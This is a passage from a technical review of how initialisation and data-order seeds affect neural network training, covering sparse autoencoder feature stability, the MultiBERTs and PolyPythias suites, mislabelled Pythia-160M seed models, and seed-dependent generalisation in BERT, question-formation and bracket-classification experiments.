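Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but together they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every SAE. This can happen when several related features lie in a plane. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, so one SAE may learn north and east while another learns north-east and north-west. The two SAEs then have no direction in common, although they cover the same information.

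Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that the mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and removing them affected the model's predictions much less. They tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments rather than broader concepts. More training reduced their number, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

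The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few features were stable across those SAEs, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Most of the reproducible features in the trained model therefore depend on what the model learned. A random network could contain useful structure that an SAE fails to pick out.

### The dictionary's own seed

Comparing two networks through dictionaries adds another source of variation, because each SAE has its own initialisation and data order. Suppose two dictionaries trained on the same network share 42 per cent of their features, while dictionaries trained on two different networks share 40 per cent. Almost all of the mismatch between the two networks' dictionaries could then come from the SAEs. Such a comparison therefore needs a second noise floor, which researchers can measure by training several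 SAEs on the same network.

Using the same seed for every SAE does not solve the problem, because latents that begin in the same positions can stay matched even if they learn different things. Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection had the same initialisation seed. They suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the same model. In two of their three published examples, the Hungarian algorithm matched latents with identical numbers (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With at least 16,384 latents to choose from, this would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

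The two latents numbered 1507 had learned the same feature, since both responded to comparative words such as those that come before "than". The two numbered 2782 had learned different features, with one responding to the word "average" and the statistical expressions around it, and the other to mathematical formatting and code. The similarity between these two was below 0.2, yet the encoder and decoder matchings both paired them, probably because of their common starting point.

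This may also explain a large gap in the overall results. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a counterpart for 66.6 per cent of latents, but only 2.2 per cent also had similarities above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, that second share rose to 28.9 per cent. By then, the SAE reconstructed the model's activations about as well as one trained on 500 million tokens, so SAEs could perform similarly without learning the same features.

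Sharing the SAE seed would be especially misleading in the four-way comparison. Networks with the same initialisation have roughly aligned coordinates, so SAEs with the same seed start from similar directions relative to what each network represents. When the initialisations differ, those starting directions are effectively unrelated. Sharing the seed would therefore increase the overlap only between networks that share an initialisation, making initialisation look more important than it is.

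A fairer comparison would use several independent SAE seeds for every network and match latents by their responses to the same text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a given property from a network's activations, is simpler but only works for features that researchers can name in advance. Van der Wal and colleagues used probes on the PolyPythias models. A probe gives each network its own score, so the two-way variance model applies directly and there are no units or latents to match.

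## Pretrained model suites that separate the two seeds

Pretraining a language model dozens of times is expensive, so most researchers who study seeds in pretraining use a few published suites of models. Almost all of these models are joint-seed runs. The main exception is a group of six Pythia models with 160 million weights. Three were meant to differ only in data order and three only in initialisation, but in October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported that the three models in the initialisation group had trained from the same starting weights. Public suites are therefore much better evidence of how far pretraining runs differ than of which seed causes the differences.

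### MultiBERTs

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT-base, which is smaller than the BERT-large model in the fine-tuning grids. They pretrained each one for two million steps with its own seed, which set both the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. No two pretraining runs share an initialisation but differ in data order, or the reverse, so the paper does not separate the two effects.

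Sellam and colleagues wanted to know how much results vary across pretraining runs in general. 25 independent runs are more informative about that than a grid of five initialisations and five data orders, which contains only five seeds of each kind. Both designs need 25 runs, and each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so compute alone does not explain this choice.

The Multi-Bootstrap is a statistical method that repeatedly draws a random sample of the models and another of the test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much a conclusion depends on the particular models and examples. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the models but 0.132 when they resampled both, so ignoring the limited supply of test examples would have made a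 doubtful difference look convincing.

The paper does separate the pretraining seed from the fine-tuning seed. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model five times and counted how often two of the resulting models gave the same answer.

| Test | Agreement, same pretrained model | Agreement, different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, misleading examples | 88.3% | 81.9% |
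| RTE | 74.3% | 73.0% |

MNLI, RTE and HANS all test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. HANS is a challenge set for models fine-tuned on MNLI. In its misleading examples, the two sentences share many words but the second does not follow from the first, as with "The dog near the cat slept" and "The cat slept". Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about two thirds of the disagreement on MNLI and HANS, and nearly all of it on RTE. On the misleading examples, though, accuracy varied by almost 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

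The pretraining seed had a much larger effect on a measure of gender bias. For each pretrained model, Sellam and colleagues trained five systems to work out which person a pronoun refers to. They calculated how closely each system's gender bias across occupations followed real employment statistics. The averages for each model's five systems had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages of five systems drawn at random from all the models.

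These two figures are enough to separate the sources. If σ²(p) is the variance between pretrained models and σ²(f) the variance between runs on the same model, then

σ²(p) + σ²(f)/5 = 0.11² = 0.0121

[σ²(p) + σ²(f)]/5 = 0.05² = 0.0025

The solution is σ²(p) = 0.0120 and σ²(f) = 0.0005, so the pretrained model accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly all. This share combines the main effects of initialisation and data order, their interaction and any noise in pretraining.

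### MultiContrievers

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 retrievers, starting from the 25 MultiBERTs. A retriever converts a query and documents into vectors, then ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. During training, the model learns to give similar vectors to passages from the same document and different vectors to passages from different documents. This training adds no new weights, so its seed controls only the order of the data. "Initialisation" here means a complete pretrained BERT, which already reflects the order of its pretraining data.

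To compare the effects of the starting model and the data order, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took the starting models that had produced the best, the worst and a middling retriever, and trained each with five new data orders. On average, the starting model affected quality more than the data order did. Quality varied much more between data orders for the worst starting model than for the best, and a good data order could still make up for a poor starting model.

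This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the starting model, because the researchers chose two of the three for their extreme scores. The same problem arose when Yang and Park chose pretrained networks to cover the full range from bad to good. "Best" and "worst" are also based on average scores over 14 retrieval datasets, and the starting model with the best average came first on only one of them.

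Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that Sellam and colleagues had also tested initialisation against data order and found that initialisation mattered more. The MultiBERTs paper by Sellam and colleagues contains no such experiment. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues may have been thinking of its comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, but a pretraining seed sets both the initialisation and the pretraining data order, so that comparison doesn't separate their effects.

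The study shows that some differences between starting models survive further training and others do not. The researchers used probes to measure how easily they could recover a person's gender or occupation from the models' representations of biographies. This varied widely between the MultiBERTs but was similar in all the retrievers trained from them. By contrast, the retrievers' retrieval scores varied widely even though their training losses were nearly identical.

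MultiBERT 13 had the most persistent fault. The retriever trained from it looked normal during training but failed on every retrieval dataset. It failed again when retrained, and twice more when retrained with new data orders. The fault therefore came from the starting model, whose vectors were already unusual. Similarities between its vectors for random biographies ranged from 0.02 to 0.58, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for other models. But the MultiBERTs vary the initialisation and data-order seeds together, so the fault cannot be traced to either seed alone.

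### PolyPythias

The PolyPythias suite of van der Wal and colleagues is larger than the MultiBERTs and covers training in more detail. It adds nine seeds to the original Pythia model at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), giving 45 new runs and a total of ten per size. Every run has 154 checkpoints: the initial weights, ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Only five of the MultiBERTs have public intermediate checkpoints.

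The main suite consists of joint-seed runs, in which a new seed also changes how documents are packed into sequences. The researchers use the suite mainly to measure how stable pretraining is, and joint seeds are adequate for that purpose.

They found that models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

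κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, pₑ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5 per cent of questions.

Agreement between the new seeds and the original Pythia model peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. The models became less alike as they improved, which Fehlauer and colleagues also found for next-token predictions. All the kappa values compare a new seed with the original model, so they would understate how much seeds typically agree if the original happened to be unusual.

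Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used between six and ten of the Pythia seeds at each model size to measure the spread, the amount by which averaging the models' predictions lowers the loss. The spread fell from 0.047 for the smallest models to 0.030 for the largest, which means that the larger models made more similar predictions. However, the loss fell in nearly the same proportion, so the spread was between 5.1 and 5.6 per cent of the loss at every size.

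### What the probing results show

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to recover seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, the names of people and places, and sentiment. Their method penalises complex probes, because an unrestricted probe can learn to assign the right labels even to random representations. At each model size, the scores rose in nearly the same way for every seed. They began to improve around step 1,000, and most levelled off around step 10,000.

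The researchers conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. The probes support this in a limited sense, since they recover the same kinds of information about equally easily from models with different seeds. But two networks can both represent parts of speech very well using different features.

The study measures the angle between probe directions only at successive checkpoints of the same run, which shows how fast one network changes but not whether two networks agree. The high correlations it reports, between 0.94 and 0.99, compare the course of training across model sizes. The seven tasks also cover information that almost any good language model needs, so we would expect stable probe scores whether or not the seeds affect rarer features.

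### Two failed runs

At 410 million weights, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 did much worse than the other eight. They were the only runs in the suite whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had spikes in their training loss.

To find out when the failed runs began to go wrong, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in sequence. The two failed runs entered one of the states too early, skipped the next and later returned to a state they had already left. They departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped.

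This has limited use as an early warning, because reliably predicting final accuracy from an unfinished run required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

The cause of the failures is unknown because each seed set both the initialisation and the data order. A harmful data order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The public data-order files are arranged by seed, not by model size, so the smaller models with seeds 3 and 4 presumably trained on the same sequences without failing, although the larger model may have been more sensitive to them. Training the seed 3 initialisation on the data order from a successful run, and the initialisation from that run on the seed 3 data order, would help to separate these possibilities.

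### The separated runs at 160 million weights

Six further models should make such comparisons possible at one size. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, describes them in the *pythia-160m-seed1* model card, which covers the whole suite. According to the card, three "data-seed" models vary only the data order and three "weight-seed" models vary only the initialisation. Seed numbers were also supposed to match across the suite, so that data-seed1 had the same data order as the joint-seed model seed1.

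If this were right, the suite would contain a small crossed design for each of the three seeds. For seed 1, it would be:

| | Original data order | Data order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original initialisation | Pythia-160M | data-seed1 |
| Initialisation 1 | weight-seed1 | seed1 |

Researchers could then estimate the interaction for any score y as

y(seed1) − y(weight-seed1) − y(data-seed1) + y(Pythia-160M)

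Tang and colleagues examined the checkpoints and found that neither weight-seed1 nor data-seed1 belonged in its place in the square. The same was true for seeds 2 and 3. Three valid squares would have been a rare chance to study interactions in language-model pretraining without training anything new, although the sample would have been small and all three would have shared the original model.

### Checking the starting weights

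A Pythia model of this size stores its weights in 148 blocks. Of these, 98 start at the same fixed values under every seed. The other 50 start at random values, and Tang and colleagues compared them with the corresponding blocks of the original Pythia-160M.

At step 0, the weight-seed models looked correct. Their distance from the original was about √2 times the size of the weights, as it should be for two independent random sets a and b of equal size, because

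‖a − b‖² ≈ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 2‖a‖²

At step 1, however, all 50 blocks matched the original exactly. Training could not have caused this, because the step size at the first step is zero, so the weights should not have moved. Something must have replaced the new random weights with the old ones.

The step 1 files could have been wrong while the training itself went as planned. To rule this out, the researchers looked at rows of the embedding matrix that correspond to no token. These padding rows never receive a gradient, because no text ever uses them. Only weight decay affects them, by shrinking them slightly at each step:

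w(final) = w(step 1) × Π (1 − αₜλ)

Here αₜ is the step size, λ is the strength of the decay, and Π denotes the product over all steps. The row shrinks but keeps its direction, so it still contains information about the initialisation after 143,000 steps.

In all three weight-seed models, every final padding row had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1. Two unrelated random rows of 768 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The finished models therefore trained from the original Pythia initialisation.

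The same checks confirmed that the data-seed models share the original initialisation, as intended, and that the joint-seed models seed1, seed2 and seed3 each have their own.

### Checking the data order

Tang and colleagues compared data orders using the embedding rows of real tokens. Early in training, a token's row changes only if the token has appeared in a batch. The first batch contains about two million tokens and covers most of the vocabulary, but some rare tokens do not appear until later. The set of rare tokens still missing at each checkpoint depends on the order of the text, so it identifies the data order.

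The similarity between two models' sets of missing tokens, A and B, is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no tokens in common. When tested on the actual training data of Pythia-160M, the method correctly identified the tokens each model had seen, except in one weight-seed model between steps 1 and 2, where some changes were too small to appear in the saved values.

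The fingerprints showed that the weight-seed models had the original data order, as intended. The data-seed models had their own data orders, which matched neither the original nor those of the joint-seed models.

| Models | Described as | What the checkpoints show |
|---|---|---|
| seed1 to seed3 | New initialisation, new order | New initialisation, new order |
| data-seed1 to data-seed3 | Original initialisation, orders of seed1 to seed3 | Original initialisation, other new orders |
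| weight-seed1 to weight-seed3 | New initialisation, original order | Original initialisation, original order |

Researchers can still use the data-seed models with Pythia-160M to study how data order matters when the initialisation is fixed. But these models cannot complete the two-by-two squares, because no joint-seed model was trained on the data in the same order as any of them.

The 45 runs in the main suite are separate from these six, so the fault does not affect the results on kappa, probing or failed runs. Other public suites also need checking. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves out one of five GPT-2 Medium models because of a known problem with its seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that one of the two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights in their comparison has no model card.

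### A trace of the discarded weights

Tang and colleagues found that the weight-seed models were not the near-copies of Pythia-160M that they should have been with the same starting weights and data order. Between steps 1 and 2, the change in their weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the change in the original model's, whereas the researchers had expected a value close to 1.

They traced the difference to Adam's running averages of past gradients. At the first step, the program apparently calculated a gradient from each model's own random weights and stored it in these averages. The original weights then replaced the random ones, but the averages remained. The second step therefore combined a gradient from the current weights with one from the discarded random weights.

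The researchers tested this on the offsets in the model's final normalisation layer, which start at zero and have an easily calculated gradient. They used each model's discarded weights to predict the update, and the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the actual update in all three models.

This disturbance was brief. With Adam's usual settings, the first gradient has a weight of 47 per cent in the running average of gradients at step 2 and less than 0.1 per cent by step 50, although it can affect the average of squared gradients for longer. Yet by the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed models, which had seen all their text in a different order.

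The result resembles the experiments in which image classifiers diverged after a tiny change at the start of training, but it is weaker evidence because differences in GPU arithmetic may have contributed. The distance between two models' weights also does not reliably show whether they lie in the same basin, as Speck and Shepard found.

The three mislabelled models can still give a rough estimate of the noise floor, because they are approximate reruns of Pythia-160M with both seeds fixed. The stray gradient may make this estimate too high.

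### The retrained models

Tang and colleagues then trained corrected versions of the weight-seed runs. Two of these use initialisation seeds 1 and 2 with the original data order and the original version of the training code. Their baseline is the eight-GPU rerun of Pythia-160M, which used the same code and hardware.

These three retrained models allow the cleanest available comparison of initialisations in the Pythia family because they share the same data order, code and type of hardware.

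A third new initialisation is harder to interpret because the researchers trained it with a newer version of the code, which they later discovered lowers the step size on a different schedule. The old code reaches its minimum step size at about step 115,000 and stays there, while the new code reaches it at step 143,000. Over the whole run, the new code's step sizes add up to about 6 per cent more than the old code's.

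This difference also showed in the padding rows, which had shrunk more in the models trained with the new code. For small steps, the logarithm of a row's total shrinkage is approximately −λ Σ αₜ, so greater shrinkage means a larger sum of step sizes. The right baseline for the third initialisation is therefore another retrained copy of Pythia-160M, which used the new code and the original seeds.

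The repair makes it possible to vary the initialisation with the data order fixed, but it does not restore the crossed design. For seed 1, the missing model is now the original initialisation trained on the data order of seed1. Training it would complete the four combinations of initialisation and data order, but the models would still have been trained on different hardware unless someone also retrained the published ones.

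### A comparison that used the mislabelled models

At least one study had already compared the weight-seed and data-seed models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, from August 2026, examines which training texts move a model towards its final weights. If θ* is the final set of weights, the contribution of the batch at step t is

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

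A positive value means the step brought the model closer to its final state. The researchers used the saved checkpoints to estimate the contributions of individual texts. In a check on a model with 70 million weights, these estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

They then sorted texts into 26 subject areas and identified the most common subjects among the top and bottom 5 per cent of contributions. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, literature was relatively prominent among the top contributions early in training, while science and computing became more prominent later. The timing and details depended on model size.

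The researchers compared models with 160 million weights in which only one of the two seeds varied. The subject patterns were highly consistent across the weight-seed models and somewhat less consistent across the data-seed models. Most of the extra variation came from one data seed, in the bottom 5 per cent. The researchers cautiously suggested that data order may affect these patterns somewhat more than initialisation does.

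The fault appears to undermine this comparison. If the weight-seed models all trained from the original initialisation on the original data, their consistency shows only that near-identical runs give similar results, and is not evidence of what a new initialisation would do. This is an inference from the findings of Tang and colleagues, who do not discuss the August study.

The data-seed results may be based on the wrong data order. The method uses the order to sample texts from the part of training in which the model saw them, but EleutherAI's public order files cover the joint seeds. If the researchers used those files for the data-seed models, they sampled texts that the models had seen at other times. The effect is probably small, since every part of a shuffled dataset contains a similar mixture of subjects.

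The researchers could not have known about the fault, which became public two months later. In July 2026, both the notes that van der Wal and colleagues attached to the public collection and the EleutherAI model card still stated that only the initialisation seed differed in the weight-seed models. It is unclear whether anyone has since corrected the notes, the card or the August paper.

Part of the August result does not depend on the mislabelled models. The researchers also compared three joint-seed runs with 160 million weights, in which both initialisation and data order did differ, and found broadly the same subject patterns in all three. Initialisation is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on this measure, whether or not data order has a larger one.

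## Which seed explains behaviour outside the training distribution

Several rules can fit the same training data equally well and give different answers only on unfamiliar inputs. Which rule a network learns often depends on its random seeds. In small networks that classify strings of brackets, changing only the initialisation seed or only the data-order seed can shift accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points, and the two seeds have effects of similar size. The published comparison does not show whether some initialisations or data orders generally favour one rule, or whether the outcome depends on how they are paired.

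### Two ways to form a question

Underspecification means that the training data do not determine which of several rules a network should learn. English question formation is a standard example. The network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

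Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so the network has to represent how the clauses fit together. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

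If the training questions include no sentences of this kind, a network can answer them all correctly with either rule. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test contains only such sentences, so a network scores 100 per cent if it follows the hierarchical rule and zero if it follows the linear one.

On familiar images, most of the spread in accuracy between networks comes from separate chance results on difficult images. But a network that has learned the wrong grammatical rule gets every test sentence wrong for the same reason, so a large spread in out-of-distribution accuracy usually means that the networks learned different things.

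*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), an early study of question formation, found that small recurrent networks varied widely across seeds. For one network design, accuracy on the first word of the question, where the two rules differ, ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. Each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the examples, so these results don't separate the two effects.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

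McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found similar variation in a model trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the HANS challenge set. A model can often get MNLI examples right by assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words. Like the linear rule for questions, this shortcut ignores sentence structure, so a model using it would wrongly judge that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

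| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | Below 0.5 |
| HANS, shared words but no entailment | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The last two rows are parts of the second row. If the models' errors in that category were independent, even a test of 1,000 sentence pairs would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, far below the 12 that McCoy and colleagues measured.

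All 100 models, whatever their seeds, failed on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". Their shared training data or pretrained weights must explain that failure. Performance was also fairly consistent across models in the other five main categories of HANS.

The runs differed in both the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples, so they were again joint-seed runs. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were also repeated. Results from the MultiBERTs later supported this, since models fine-tuned from different pretraining runs agreed less often on HANS than models fine-tuned from the same run.

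### Basins that match strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and asked whether those with different strategies lay in different basins. They measured loss along the straight line between two models, but the usual loss barrier can miss a bump that lies between two dips. They therefore looked for the highest barrier on any part of the line:

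convexity gap = max over all pairs of points A and B on the line of barrier(A, B)

This measure sorted the models into two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence largely as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster did better when the words were the same but the structure was different. They still had not fully learned what entailment means, because they tended to use another shortcut and assume that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it. That shortcut fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

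Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters among models trained to recognise duplicate questions. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary between the clusters drifted into the one that generalised better, but those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there. More training would therefore not have changed most models' strategies.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the 100 models by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS accuracy, but the original results are less clear-cut. Models near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side, and the two clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on MNLI itself.

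One seed set both the classifier's starting weights and the data order, so the results do not show which of them determined the basin a model reached. A crossed design with ten classifier initialisations and ten data orders would also have taken 100 runs, and could have shown whether a model's cluster depended on its initialisation, its data order or neither.

### Runs that commit and runs that do not

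Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, returned to question formation to learn why different seeds lead to different rules. They trained small language models from random weights, usually with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. According to their appendix, runs differed in both initialisation and data order, so these are also joint-seed runs, but the study still shows what kind of outcome the seeds affect.

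The training data mixed questions with statements that the model only had to copy. Copying does not involve moving an auxiliary, so these statements could contain a clause in the middle (centre embedding), as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", without revealing the rule for forming questions.

The copied statements strongly influenced which rule the models followed. When all of them had centre embedding, most models followed the hierarchical rule on new questions. When 99 per cent lacked it, models consistently followed the linear rule. Without any statements to copy, none of the 50 runs exceeded 75 per cent on the out-of-distribution test.

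With mixed data, many runs never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the change in its OOD accuracy from one test to the next:

total variation = (1/T) Σ |accuracy(t) − accuracy(t − 1)|

T is the number of tests. A run that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has a total variation of 60 points. A run that switches once, from zero to 100 per cent, has a total variation of 0.7 points over 300,000 steps, so the measure distinguishes a single change of rule from repeated swings.

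In these experiments, every stable run ended at either zero or 100 per cent accuracy. When a tenth of the copied statements had no centre embedding, some stable runs followed one rule and some the other. The unstable runs ended at scores in between. This pattern is partly expected, because accuracy has less room to fluctuate near zero or 100 per cent. But a run can be stable without following a rule. When the copied statements had very few distinct sentence structures, models memorised those structures and handled similar sentences correctly, but did not extend the rule to other sentences.

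The unstable runs complicate any comparison of seeds. If a model's accuracy is still swinging when the researchers stop training, its final score depends partly on when they stopped. In a crossed design, that variation would look like interaction or noise, even if the two seeds clearly affected which runs eventually settle and which rule they settle on.

The timing also matters for the idea that training selects from initial structure. On the original version of the data, all 30 runs that Qin and colleagues plotted scored zero on the OOD test when their training loss levelled off. They all followed the linear rule at that point and diverged later, so a network's first rule did not predict its final one. The initial weights could still have influenced which runs changed to the hierarchical rule.

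This also differs from the image classifiers, whose basin was determined early in training. A branching experiment that starts after the loss has levelled off would show whether the data order still matters at that point.

### Same or different?

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating data order. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. They used random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They fine-tuned each model on one of these four kinds of object and tested it out of distribution on the other three.

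A network can solve the training task by learning to compare objects in general or by using a cue that works only for the kind of object it was trained on. Two combinations of network and training data usually led to the general solution, but not with every seed. A vision transformer trained on squiggles reached nearly 100 per cent on the other kinds of object with four of five seeds and did much worse with the fifth. A convolutional network trained on handwritten characters exceeded 80 per cent with three of five seeds and did substantially worse with the other two. In both cases, the weaker runs were worse on all three out-of-distribution tests.

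Tartaglini and colleagues attribute this split to data order. They write that the division of the data into batches was the only source of randomness, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. But they also added a new linear classifier to each network, and such layers normally start with random weights. Unless the classifier started with the same weights in every run, these were joint-seed runs like those with BERT. The classifier is much smaller than the rest of the network, but in other experiments changing a single weight made networks diverge.

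The number of runs is also small. If one result in five is weak, the 95 per cent interval for the true proportion is about 1 to 72 per cent, and if two are weak, it is 5 to 85 per cent. Tartaglini and colleagues noticed the pattern after examining many combinations, and no other combination showed a gap on all three tests.

If the classifier's starting weights were fixed, the study shows that data order alone can determine whether a pretrained network generalises. Even then, it would not show that order matters more than initialisation, because the initialisation did not vary.

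In most runs, fine-tuning the vision transformer did more than attach a label to a solution that the pretrained network already represented in a simple form. When the researchers left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on squiggles, it scored 81.9 per cent on new squiggles but averaged 53.2 per cent on the other objects, close to chance.

### Bracket networks with both seeds separated

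*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* provides the fullest evidence from varying the two seeds separately. Its bracket task resembles question formation, with counting the brackets in place of the linear rule and checking that they nest in place of the hierarchical one. The researchers trained 270 networks, one for every pairing of five initialisation seeds and three data-order seeds at each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. All of them learned to classify familiar strings almost perfectly.

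To compare the two seeds, the researchers took networks that differed in only one seed and calculated the range of their out-of-distribution accuracy (the highest score minus the lowest). A range tends to be wider with more networks, so they used only three of the five initialisations, to match the three data orders. The ranges were distributed similarly for both seeds. Many were at least 10 percentage points, and the largest exceeded 90 for each seed. The researchers concluded that initialisation and data order are equally influential.

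How much the seeds could affect the results depended on the network's design. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, whatever its seeds. Every two-layer network trained with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. Results for three-layer networks varied greatly. LSTMs, a second type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, always scored above 60 per cent. An average over all settings therefore combines cases in which the seeds could change the result with cases in which the design almost determined it.

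### What the ranges leave out

The range for one seed includes its interaction with the other, as the standard deviations in the BERT grids do, so equal ranges do not show that each seed has an effect of its own. The invented grids below show OOD accuracy for three initialisations and three data orders. In each cell, the network has learned either the hierarchical rule (100) or the linear one (0).

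| | Grid A: orders 1, 2, 3 | Grid B: orders 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation 1 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Initialisation 2 | 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Initialisation 3 | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0 |

In grid A, varying one seed while holding the other fixed always gives a range of 100 points. But every initialisation averages 33 per cent, and so does every data order. Knowing only one seed therefore doesn't help predict which rule the network learns, because all the variation comes from the interaction between the two seeds.

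In grid B, initialisation 1 leads to the hierarchical rule with any data order, and order 1 leads to it with any initialisation. Varying either seed while the other is fixed gives one range of zero and two of 100. The main effect of each seed accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 20. Comparing ranges would make the two seeds look equally influential in both grids, although initialisation 1 reliably produces the hierarchical rule only in grid B.

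Small numbers of seeds make ranges even harder to interpret. Suppose each network learns the hierarchical rule with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that three networks include both rules is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

If p is the probability that a network learns one of the two rules, the chance of seeing both rules among three networks is 75 per cent for p = 0.5 but only 27 per cent for p = 0.1. Nearly three quarters of trios with p = 0.1 would therefore have a range of zero, even though the outcome varies between seeds. With five networks, the chance of seeing both rules at p = 0.1 rises to 41 per cent.

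The bracket experiment has a crossed design, and the researchers have published all 270 networks. Anyone could therefore improve on the existing analysis, without training new networks, by estimating the main effects of the two seeds and the remainder for each of the 18 settings. Each setting has only one network per pairing of seeds, so this would not separate interaction from noise, but it would show whether some initialisations favour nesting across data orders.

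### Describing outcomes as probabilities

When networks tend to learn one rule or the other, the mean score can be one that no network gets. If half score zero and half score 100 per cent, the mean is 50 per cent. The standard deviation is also ambiguous, because it is 30 points whether 10 or 90 per cent of networks learn the hierarchical rule.

It is more informative to report the probability of each rule. For initialisation i, let

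πᵢ = the share of data orders with which initialisation i leads to the hierarchical rule

A similar share can be calculated for each data order. If the starting weights decide the rule, every πᵢ will be close to zero or one. If data order decides it, the shares for the data orders will be close to zero or one. If the combination of the two decides it, both sets of shares will be close to the overall proportion, but repeated runs with the same two seeds will produce the same rule.

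Estimating πᵢ takes many data orders. Suppose the two rules are equally likely and the initialisation has no effect. With three data orders, an initialisation still has a one in four chance of leading to the same rule every time, so one or two of five initialisations would typically seem to determine the rule. With 20 data orders, that chance falls to about one in 500,000.

Two categories may not be enough, because 18 of the bracket networks followed neither rule on unfamiliar strings. They accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. All 18 were among the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, a rate of 60 per cent. With so few networks, the true probability that a network of this kind behaves this way could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent, and the range is probably wider because the networks shared seeds.

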